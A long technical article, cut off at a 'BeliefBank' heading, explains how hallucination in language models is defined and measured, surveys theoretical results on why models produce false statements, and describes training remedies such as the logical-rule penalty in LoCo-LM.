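# Training generative models against known facts to reduce hallucination: logical rules, synthetic data, human feedback and regularisation

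## What hallucination is, and how known facts can enter training

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and then produces new material of the same kind. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text. Much of it is accurate, but some is fluent, specific and false, such as a wrong date of birth or a book that its supposed author never wrote. Researchers call such an output a hallucination. Some remedies train the model using something developers already trust, such as an encyclopedia, a logical rule or the judgment of a human reader. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

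*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. This excludes errors such as misspellings, which nobody would call hallucinations. As an example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

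Some papers define hallucination differently. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also counts logical contradictions and content with no reliable basis. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) would reserve the word for confident errors, so a false answer openly offered as a guess would not count. This has some merit, since a reader who sees an answer marked as a guess knows to check it. But the common tests grade answers as right, wrong or declined and mostly ignore hedging, so it is more practical to define hallucination as output that is plausible and false.

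Hallucinations also differ in what they contradict. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, like the birthdays above. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with text that the user supplied, as when a summary gives a different date from the document it summarises. A faithful summary of a false document is therefore still false, even though it contains no intrinsic hallucination. Training on known facts mainly helps to reduce extrinsic hallucinations.

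To measure such errors, experimenters need a facts set T, which contains the statements that count as true for the task. Nobody has all of T, so they use a stand-in, such as a database, a body of documents or an automatic checker. Every stand-in has gaps and mistakes, so experimenters will record some true statements as hallucinations because the stand-in lacks them.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

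loss = − log p(next token | preceding tokens)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole corpus. The loss doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence that many websites repeat gets a high probability, just as a true one would. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if its training corpus contained none.

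Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps this loss and changes the data. Developers collect example prompts with target answers, and training raises the probability of each target answer given its prompt. This turns a base model, which only continues text, into a model that answers questions.

Preference tuning works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a program has marked one answer as better. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

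loss = − log σ( β [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy of it from before the tuning. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the worse answer does.

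Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers, without needing target answers. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. Since a model can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probability distribution has moved from that of the frozen starting copy. Kalai and colleagues list DPO and RL from human or AI feedback among the techniques that have already reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

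### Where each remedy acts

Developers can put known facts into the training data as synthetic text. A model rewrites a trusted source in many forms, or derives new statements from ones known to be true, and developers train on the result during pretraining or fine-tuning. Developers can also use a logical rule, such as "every albatross is a bird", during fine-tuning by adding a term to the loss. The term gets larger as the model's answers become less likely to satisfy the rule.

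Human judgments can enter training as target answers in SFT, as marked pairs in preference tuning or as the source of the reward in RL. In preference tuning and RL, an automatic fact check can replace the person, marking or scoring each answer by comparing it with a trusted source. Regularisation is an extra term or constraint that penalises or rules out unwanted solutions. It is especially important when fine-tuning adds new facts, because penalising drift from an earlier copy of the model can protect the facts the model has already learned.

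Yona and colleagues distinguish two ways to make a model more reliable: giving it more facts, and improving its ability to tell facts it has learned from those it has not. They argue that most progress on factual questions has come from giving models more facts. Synthetic text does this, while a reward for declining to answer affects only when the model answers.

A model with a search tool can also look facts up when it answers. This remedy differs from training because it leaves the parameters unchanged. As Yona and colleagues point out, such a model still has to decide when to search and how much to rely on the results, so what it learned in training still matters.

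### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30, usually by outputting "I don't know". Its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions, 29% of the questions it answered, or 40% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | This model | A model that always declines |
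|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 right / 100 questions | 50% | 0% |
| Attempted accuracy | 50 right / 70 attempts | 71% | undefined |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 20 / 100 | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | 20 / 70 | 29% | undefined |
| Wrong answers among questions it did not get right | 20 / 50 | 40% | 0% |
| Net score | 50 right − 20 wrong | 30 | 0 |

A model that always declines to answer makes no errors but is useless. An error rate therefore means little without a measure of coverage, the amount of true information the model still gives. For short questions, accuracy measures coverage.

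Accuracy alone has the opposite fault, because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines when unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists largely because most benchmarks grade this way and developers optimise for benchmarks. A net score removes much of the incentive to guess. A guess with probability p of being right changes the net score by 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half. F1, another common summary, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, and it is more lenient towards guessing. The model in the table has an F1 of 59%, and an extra guess would raise that figure whenever its chance of being right exceeded about 29%.

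Declining to answer reduces a model's errors but can also withhold correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues that used confidence signals of realistic quality, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

### The tests

SimpleQA, from OpenAI, consists of short factual questions with a single answer. Human workers wrote the questions, and OpenAI selected those that were difficult for GPT-4. Google later produced a cleaner version of 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, rebalancing the topics and correcting the answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports on its page *SimpleQA Verified* that 22% of the answers are dates, 20% are people and 19% are numbers. A second model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google reports F1, while Epoch AI reports plain accuracy.

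Epoch AI also changed the prompt in August 2026 because models declined to answer at very different rates. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI now tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that it should give its best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores compare stored knowledge more fairly, but they give almost no information about whether a model declines when it should. The change also shows how much a hallucination rate depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model.

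Long answers need another method because a long answer, such as a biography, can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a generated biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains three claims. The birthplace and the number of prizes are right, but the second prize was in chemistry, so the sentence scores two out of three. A model can raise its score by writing less and keeping to safe statements, so the number of true claims must be reported with the percentage.

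### How often leading models hallucinate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful source of current figures, because it reports accuracy alongside a score that penalises wrong answers. It tests whether models can recall facts and recognise gaps in their knowledge. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains. The main measure is a net score like the one in the table, from −100 to 100. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, which is 40% in the worked example.

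That denominator is easy to misread. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and explained the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which means it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. This fits the net score of 13 in the same article. That was the highest score in the article, and only five models scored above zero, the score of a model that always declines. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind the benchmark, also found in November 2025 that leading models scored only slightly above zero.

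By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24% of all questions, which offset the gain in correct answers and left the net score unchanged. In Anthropic's own closed-book tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 also declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 on the same question set, one point above Fable 5.1.

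In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In the newest results, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first at its highest setting, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly 13% of its attempts and a little over half of the questions it did not get right. The questions are hard by design, so these figures don't estimate how often a model errs in everyday use. Leaked answers probably do not explain the scores, since results on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

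Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, at 4% of the questions it did not get right. It therefore answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's share. It also answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 holds the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini's is at most 64. With so few wrong answers, Gemini cannot have got much more than two-thirds of the questions right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, because it often declines to answer.

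## A proof that true training data alone is not enough

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch* that training a model only on true statements does not guarantee true output. A learner that has to choose from a fixed set of models may pick one whose output is entirely false, even when the set contains a faultless one. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, also identifies a kind of prior knowledge that would prevent this and calculates how much data a learner would then need.

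### Facts, data and learners

Let X be the set of all sentences, true or false, so that the facts set T is a part of X. A generative model is a probability distribution p over X, which means that it gives each sentence a probability and the probabilities add up to 1. Its hallucination rate is the probability it gives to sentences outside T:

hall(p, T) = Pr[x is not in T], where x is a sentence drawn from p

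The denominator is everything the model outputs. There are no prompts in this version, which keeps the mathematics simple.

The training sentences are drawn from another distribution, q, which Wu and colleagues call the demonstrator. A demonstrator is faithful if it never produces a falsehood, meaning hall(q, T) = 0, and the paper assumes a faithful demonstrator throughout. A learner is any procedure that turns n training sentences into a model. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training sentences, the model's hallucination rate stays below a chosen limit ε, where δ is small.

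A proper learner must choose its model from a fixed family, such as all the models one neural network design can express with different parameters. An improper learner may output any distribution. Ordinary neural network training is proper learning, although the family is enormous.

If the learned model gives every set of sentences a probability within ε of the demonstrator's, it gives falsehoods a total probability of at most ε, because the demonstrator gives them zero. But this requires a model family that contains a close match to the demonstrator, and enough data to find that match. Nobody can check either condition, because the demonstrator's distribution is unknown.

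### Two worlds that produce the same data

Theorem 1 covers the case where no model in the family matches the data. For the proof, Wu and colleagues represent statements as points on a line from 0 to 1. The family has two models. Model 1 spreads its probability evenly over the left half of the line, and model 2 does the same over the right half.

The proof then uses two possible worlds. In world 1, every point in the left half of the line is true, but only a finite number of randomly placed points in the right half are true. Half of the training data comes from the left half and half from the true points on the right. World 2 is the mirror image.

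In world 1, model 1 never hallucinates. Model 2 always does, because a point drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of landing exactly on one of finitely many true points. In world 2, model 1 always hallucinates.

The learner has to tell from its sample which world it is in. In both worlds about half the points fall on each side. The only difference is that in world 1 the points on the right come from a finite list, so sooner or later one of them will appear twice. Until that happens, samples from the two worlds follow the same distribution, because the points on the list were placed at random. Wu and colleagues make the list much longer than 2n² for a sample of n, so the probability that the sample contains a repetition is below 1/4, by the same calculation as in the birthday problem. For 1,000 training examples, a list of two million true points is long enough.

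Suppose some learner picked the right model with probability at least 2/3 in each world. It would choose model 1 at least 2/3 of the time in world 1 and at most 1/3 of the time in world 2, a difference of at least 1/3. But the choice depends only on the sample, and the samples differ only when a point repeats, so the difference must be below 1/4. This contradiction means that any learner picks the wholly false model more than a third of the time in at least one of the worlds.

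A larger sample doesn't help, because for every n there is a pair of worlds with a longer list. But for one fixed pair of worlds, enough data would reveal the repetitions. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every world, but a learner may still do well in a particular one.

This differs from the usual situation in learning theory, where known methods can find, in any finite family, a model at most about three times as far from the data source as the best one in the family. That guarantee rules nothing out here, because the best model in world 1 is at distance 1/2 from the demonstrator. The bound is therefore about 3/2, and the largest possible distance is 1.

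### A model that may be 99% false

Example 3 in the paper does not require a continuous line. Suppose two accounts of a scientist's life, A and B, each contain 100 statements and share only one, that she was born in Warsaw. The learner is told that one account is entirely true and that the other is true only in the shared statement. It must choose between a model that outputs the statements in A with equal probability and one that does the same for B.

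The training data consists of the sentence "She was born in Warsaw", repeated. The sentence is true under both accounts, so a million copies are no more useful than one. Whatever method the learner uses, even a coin toss, it picks one of the two models with probability at least one half. If the other account is true, 99 of the 100 statements that model can output are false, so its hallucination rate is 99%.

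An improper learner could avoid this by outputting only the birthplace. The proper learner fails because both of its models cover far more than the data supports. The example is extreme, since a real network can express a vast number of distributions, including cautious ones. But the training data alone does not favour a cautious model, so the training objective would have to.

### Why repeating the data is not enough

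A learner that only reproduces its training sentences never hallucinates if those sentences are true, but it is useless because a search of the training data would do the same job. Wu and colleagues exclude this learner by requiring the learned model to be at least as informative as the demonstrator, on a measure chosen beforehand. One such measure is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more statements. Another is the probability that the model assigns to statements absent from the training data, which is zero for the memorising learner.

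A model needs some knowledge of T to go beyond the data safely. Wu and colleagues represent this knowledge as a concept class C, a collection of candidate fact sets that includes the true one. In the example above, C contains just the two accounts. How much a class helps depends on its flexibility, for which the standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC-dimension.

A class shatters a set of statements if every way of marking each one true or false agrees with some candidate in the class. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Suppose the facts are the years in which a bridge was open, and the learner knows only that they form one unbroken stretch. The class shatters the years 1900 and 1950, because there are possible stretches that contain both, either one alone, or neither. It can't shatter any three years, because no unbroken stretch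 contains the first and last but leaves out the middle one. The VC-dimension is therefore 2, however many possible stretches there are.

Birthdays are different, because a learner can't infer one person's birthday from another's. If the class allows any combination of birthdays for m people, its VC-dimension is m. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states more generally that a class that can represent m arbitrary, independent facts has a VC-dimension of at least m.

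### A learning rule that limits hallucination

Theorem 2 states that if C has finite VC-dimension, an improper learner can keep its hallucination rate below any chosen ε and still be as informative as the demonstrator. The proof gives a rule for doing so:

1. Discard every candidate fact set that lacks one of the training sentences. Call the remaining collection Cₙ.
2. Keep only the models whose hallucination rate would be at most ε under every candidate in Cₙ.
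3. Of these, output the most informative.

In symbols, where I(p) is the measure of information:

choose p to maximise I(p), subject to hall(p, T) ≤ ε for every T in Cₙ

Step 1 never eliminates the true set of facts, because that set contains all the training sentences. Any model that passes step 2 therefore has a real-world hallucination rate of at most ε, even if the sample is tiny. The amount of data affects only informativeness. With enough examples, every remaining candidate set contains all but a fraction ε of what the demonstrator produces. The demonstrator then passes step 2 itself, so the model chosen in step 3 must be at least as informative. With little data, the rule falls back on statements that the remaining candidate sets share.

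With ε = 0.05, entropy as the measure and no statements outside the two accounts, the rule gives the birthplace 90% of the probability. It spreads 5% over the other statements in A and 5% over those in B. The resulting model is wrong 5% of the time whichever account is true.

Wu and colleagues describe this use of the concept class as regularisation. The class only rules out models that would be wrong too often in some world that the data still allows. It doesn't determine what the model should output, and nobody has to label individual sentences.

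### How much data the rule needs

The number of examples that suffices is at most a constant times

( d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

where d is the VC-dimension. For d = 50, a hallucination limit of 5% and 99% confidence, this is (50 × 3.00 + 4.61) / 0.05, or about 3,100. The proof leaves the constant unspecified, so the formula is more useful for comparisons than for planning. Halving ε to 2.5% raises the figure to about 7,600, while increasing the confidence to 99.9% adds only about 50.

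For a million independent facts and the same 5% limit, the formula gives about 60 million examples. A web-scale corpus could hold that many, although *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* calls the data requirement for such facts prohibitive. The more serious problem is that the theorem only requires the model to be as informative as its source, so it guarantees nothing about birthdays that the source never mentions.

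Theorem 3 gives a lower bound, proportional to d/ε, on the number of examples every learner needs for some classes. The proof uses one statement that is always true and 2d others, of which d are true. The demonstrator mostly repeats the first, so a small sample contains few of the rest. A model as informative as the demonstrator must put some probability on statements outside the sample, with no way to distinguish the true ones from the false. The paper puts the chance that such a statement is false at three quarters or more. This appears to be a slip, since a direct count gives d/(2d − k) after k of the d true statements have appeared, which is at least one half. The correction lowers the constant in the bound from 3/128 to 1/64, but the bound remains proportional to d/ε. Applied directly to d = 50 and ε = 0.05, the corrected bound gives a minimum of about 16 examples. The upper and lower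 bounds grow in nearly the same way, but they are too far apart to show how many examples are actually needed.

Some classes are also much easier than their VC-dimension suggests. If a large set of statements is known to be true under every candidate, the learner can output only those and never hallucinate, however uncertain the other statements are.

### When the model must come from a fixed family

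A proper learner needs sufficiently informative data as well as knowledge of C. In the example of the two accounts, it failed even though the class was known and had a VC-dimension of only 1. Theorem 4 gives the precise condition. For every ε there must be a threshold ξ such that one model in the family has a hallucination rate of at most ε under every candidate that contains all but a fraction ξ of the demonstrator's output. So once the data has eliminated the candidates that fit it badly, at least one available model must have a low hallucination rate under all those that remain.

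The two accounts can meet this condition with a small change. Suppose A is true and one training sentence in ten comes from the 99 statements found only in A. A single such sentence rules out B, and the chance of seeing none in 44 sentences is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%.

The sample size in Theorem 4 has the same form as before, with ξ in place of ε. If ξ must be 0.01, the sample size for d = 50 and 99% confidence rises from about 3,100 to about 23,500, again times a constant. The condition is close to the weakest possible. If it fails and the number of candidates is finite, then for every proper learner there is some world in which the learner exceeds the limit with a probability of at least one divided by the number of models in the family.

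### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 doesn't indicate how often an ordinary model will hallucinate. An earlier result does, for one kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can infer from other facts. They assume that the model is calibrated. In their sense, this means that if one groups statements by the probability the model gives them, each group's total probability matches its share of the true source. Their bound is roughly

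hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − a small error term

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 birthday statements, and 2,000 of them concern people mentioned only once. By a method Alan Turing devised, the chance that the next statement from the same source concerns someone new is about 2,000/10,000, or 20%. About 20% of a calibrated model's output will therefore be birthday claims missing from the corpus. The model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of those claims will be false.

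The bound applies only to facts that tend to appear once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that recur, such as references to books and articles, or systematic facts, such as arithmetic. Better network designs or training methods could remove errors on both kinds of fact.

In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, as expected if calibration contributes to hallucination.

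Giving up calibration doesn't solve the problem, however, if the model still makes new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the calibration assumption and look only at how much probability a model puts on statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that, given the data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose at most 1,000 statements are true, a million remain unseen, and the model puts 30% of its probability on unseen ones. Their bound implies that the model's hallucination rate is at least 29.4% with 95% probability. Collecting more data doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

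The proof depends on the second assumption, which no longer holds if a rule marks some unseen statements as false or a person checks the output. Wu and colleagues' concept class is a general way to describe the knowledge that such a rule or person provides.

### Generating compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 by comparing generation with an easier task. In this task, a program receives a mixture that is half valid statements and half errors chosen at random, and has to sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: it accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

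generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ, in this formula only, measures miscalibration at that threshold.

In the proof, each error that the sorter accepts has more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so if the sorter accepts many errors, the model generates many errors. If the sorter rejects many valid statements, calibration implies that the model puts a similar amount of probability on rejected statements. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that amount, and errors must account for the rest.

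A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the sorter errs on 10% of the mixture and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 18%. The argument also applies beyond arbitrary facts, because a model can sort badly when its design is poorly suited to a task, such as counting letters.

Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and output "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Their inequality implies that such a system can't be calibrated, so developers have to depart from the pretraining objective to get one.

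### Breadth, and the value of false examples

The database avoids errors by covering very little. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a model could avoid errors and still cover everything. They suppose that the true statements form an infinite set, one of a list of candidate sets. A model is consistent if it outputs only true statements that were not in its training data, and it has breadth if it can output all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) had shown that consistency alone is possible for every such list, given enough examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most lists, no model that generates text one token at a time can have both consistency and breadth, even with unlimited data.

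The reason is that one could use a model with both properties to identify the true candidate, by testing whether any given statement was among its possible outputs. Work on formal languages going back to the 1960s had shown that true examples alone usually aren't enough to identify it. Every example that fits the true set also fits any larger set that contains it, so true examples can never rule out the larger set. A single statement marked as false can do so if the larger set contains it. With both true and false examples, a model can have both consistency and breadth for every list of candidates. The researchers see this as a theoretical argument for human feedback after pretraining.

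*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about detectors. A detector trained only on true statements usually can't learn to recognise hallucinations, but one also trained on statements labelled as false can.

These results are stricter than Wu and colleagues' Theorem 2, because a single false statement, even with a tiny probability, makes a model inconsistent. They also require full coverage. If a model only has to keep producing new true statements, VC-dimension is not the right measure of difficulty. In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) replace it with a quantity based on the statements that all the surviving candidates share. They find classes in which a learner can generate true statements but can't learn to tell them from false ones, and other classes where the reverse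 holds.

Later work allows some errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let a generator make mistakes forever, as long as their share of its output stays below a limit. For every error rate, they construct a collection of candidate sets that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. These collections are uncountable, meaning that no list could contain all their members, so the result has little direct bearing on real models. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds the requirement that important statements appear early. A generator that eventually stops making errors can't both meet this requirement and achieve breadth, but one that keeps making occasional errors can do both to a meaningful degree.

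### From the theorem to a training method

Wu and colleagues' rule can't be used to train a language model as it stands, because someone would first have to supply a concept class that contains the true facts set. The paper mentions sets that a neural network can recognise as one possibility, but the VC-dimension of a large network is very large. The rule also depends on perfect data, because a single false training sentence would make step 1 discard the true set. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) studies imperfect data in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting and finds that proper learners are as powerful as improper ones when the data is clean but much more limited when it is contaminated.

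Computation is a further obstacle. Step 2 compares every possible model with every surviving candidate, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is inefficient. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) examines a closely related task, in which the learner must sample almost evenly from all the true statements. The amount of data needed again grows with the VC-dimension, but the running time may be exponential. The paper also proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some classes have no efficient learner, even though a program can quickly find a candidate that fits labelled examples and quickly sample from any candidate it is given. Faster algorithms must therefore exploit the structure of a particular class.

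Theorem 2 also puts no limit on model size. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that limited memory causes hallucination even with perfect data, and even if everything the model hasn't seen counts as false. When facts are rare among plausible statements, a system that recognises every stored fact and wrongly accepts a fraction f of falsehoods needs about log₂(1/f) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for f = 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%, and the requirement grows without limit as f approaches zero. When memory runs short, the best strategy under the usual loss is to keep high confidence in all the facts and accept some falsehoods with equal confidence. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) derives a similar bound for a model that must use part of its capacity for general rules. If only 1.44 bits per fact remain and true facts are rare, the model accepts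 at least 37% of false statements.

A learner doesn't need a full description of T if it can have particular statements checked for validity. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018) introduced a method that uses such checks. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) reduces the number of checks needed when the set of valid statements comes from a class of limited VC-dimension. In practice, human reviewers and automatic fact checkers do the checking.

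Developers can also replace the hard limit on hallucination with a penalty. The following illustration is not from Wu and colleagues' paper:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × estimated hallucination rate

The estimate might be the share of sampled outputs that a checker rejects, and λ is the weight given to that share. Suppose one model has a prediction loss of 2.0 and a rejection rate of 10%, and another has a loss of 2.2 and a rejection rate of 2%. With λ = 1 the totals are 2.10 and 2.22, so training favours the first model. With λ = 5 they are 2.50 and 2.30, so it favours the second. The totals are equal at λ = 2.5. A hard limit of 5% on the rejection rate would rule out the first model whatever its prediction loss.

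An optimisation algorithm can reduce a penalised loss step by step if the penalty changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The probability that a model's answers satisfy a logical rule changes smoothly, unlike a count of rejected outputs, and the fine-tuning method LoCo-LM calculates its penalty, the semantic loss, from that probability. However, training this way gives up the guarantee that the hallucination rate will stay below a given limit, because the model can still exceed any such limit if breaking the rules improves its predictions enough.

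## Logical rules as a training penalty: LoCo-LM

LoCo-LM ("logically consistent language model") fine-tunes a model on a few known facts together with rules that connect them. If the facts include "an albatross is a bird" and the rules include "every bird is an animal", training makes the model more likely to treat "an albatross is an animal" as true, even if the listed facts don't include it. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) tests the method mainly on Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from 2023. Current models are much stronger, so the differences between training methods matter more here than the scores.

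### Beliefs as probabilities

Logical rules apply to statements that are true or false, but a language model outputs tokens. Calanzone and colleagues therefore turn a statement into a question, such as "Is an albatross a bird?", and take the probability that the next token is "yes", which they call the model's belief in the statement. When they test a model, they count the statement as accepted if the most likely next token is "yes" or an equivalent.

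The LoCo-LM paper distinguishes four kinds of consistency. A model is factually consistent if its answers match a knowledge base. Negation consistency requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the family, failed this test by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Implication consistency requires a model that accepts the first part of a rule to accept the second. The same model accepted that an albatross is an animal and also that it is a virus, despite a rule that no animal is a virus. Reverse implication consistency requires a model that rejects the second part of a rule to reject the first. For example, if every organism is a living thing, then anything that is not a living thing is not an organism.

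Testers can check an implication against the truth values in the knowledge base or against the model's other answers. The second check measures self-consistency, which a model can achieve while getting the facts wrong.

### The semantic loss

An assignment marks every statement in a rule as true or false. To get its probability, one multiplies together the belief in each statement marked true and one minus the belief in each statement marked false. The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the assignments that satisfy the rule:

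semantic loss = − log Σ p(z), summed over every such assignment z

Suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal", and the model assigns probability 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.6 to "a daffodil is mortal".

| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | no |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
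| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |

The probabilities of the three permitted assignments add up to 0.64, so the loss is −log 0.64, or 0.45. Training can reduce it by raising the belief that a daffodil is mortal. At 0.9, the rule's probability would be 0.91 and the loss 0.09. But training can also reduce the loss by wrongly lowering the belief that a daffodil is a flower, because an implication holds whenever its first part is false. If that belief fell to 0.1 and the belief that a daffodil is mortal stayed at 0.6, the rule's probability would be 0.96 and the loss only 0.04.

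In an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari acknowledge that the loss can hinder factuality in this way. They solve the problem by adding the known truth value of the first statement to the rule, which becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". Only the top row of the table satisfies this version, so the rule's probability is 0.54 and the loss is 0.62. The loss now falls only when the beliefs rise.

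Since −log(0.9 × 0.6) equals −log 0.9 − log 0.6, the loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on two questions whose correct answers are both "yes". If the knowledge base marks the first statement as false, the rule doesn't constrain the second, and the loss is the same as in fine-tuning on one question whose correct answer is "no". For a single implication, therefore, the rule only adds a label for the conclusion. Deductive Closure Training also uses such consequences, but writes them out as training text.

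The semantic loss contributes more when a rule allows several answers. A negation rule, for example, requires opposite answers to two questions without specifying which answer is right.

### Compiling rules into circuits

A rule about k statements has 2ᵏ possible true/false assignments, more than a million for 20 statements. To avoid listing them, Calanzone and colleagues compile each rule into a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the same sum.

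Take two rules together: if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal, and if it breathes, it is an animal. Five of the eight assignments satisfy both, but a circuit needs only two branches. Either the albatross is an animal, and the other two statements can take any value, or it is not an animal, and both of the others must be false:

p(both rules hold) = a + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Here a, b and c are the beliefs that it is an animal, that it is a bird and that it breathes. With values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.706. The branches can't both be true, so adding them counts nothing twice.

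Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that the time to evaluate a circuit, and to work out how training should change each belief, is proportional to the circuit's size. In the worst case a circuit is exponentially larger than the rule it represents, but practical rules usually repeat enough structure to keep their circuits compact. In LoCo-LM's main experiment, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

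### BeliefBank

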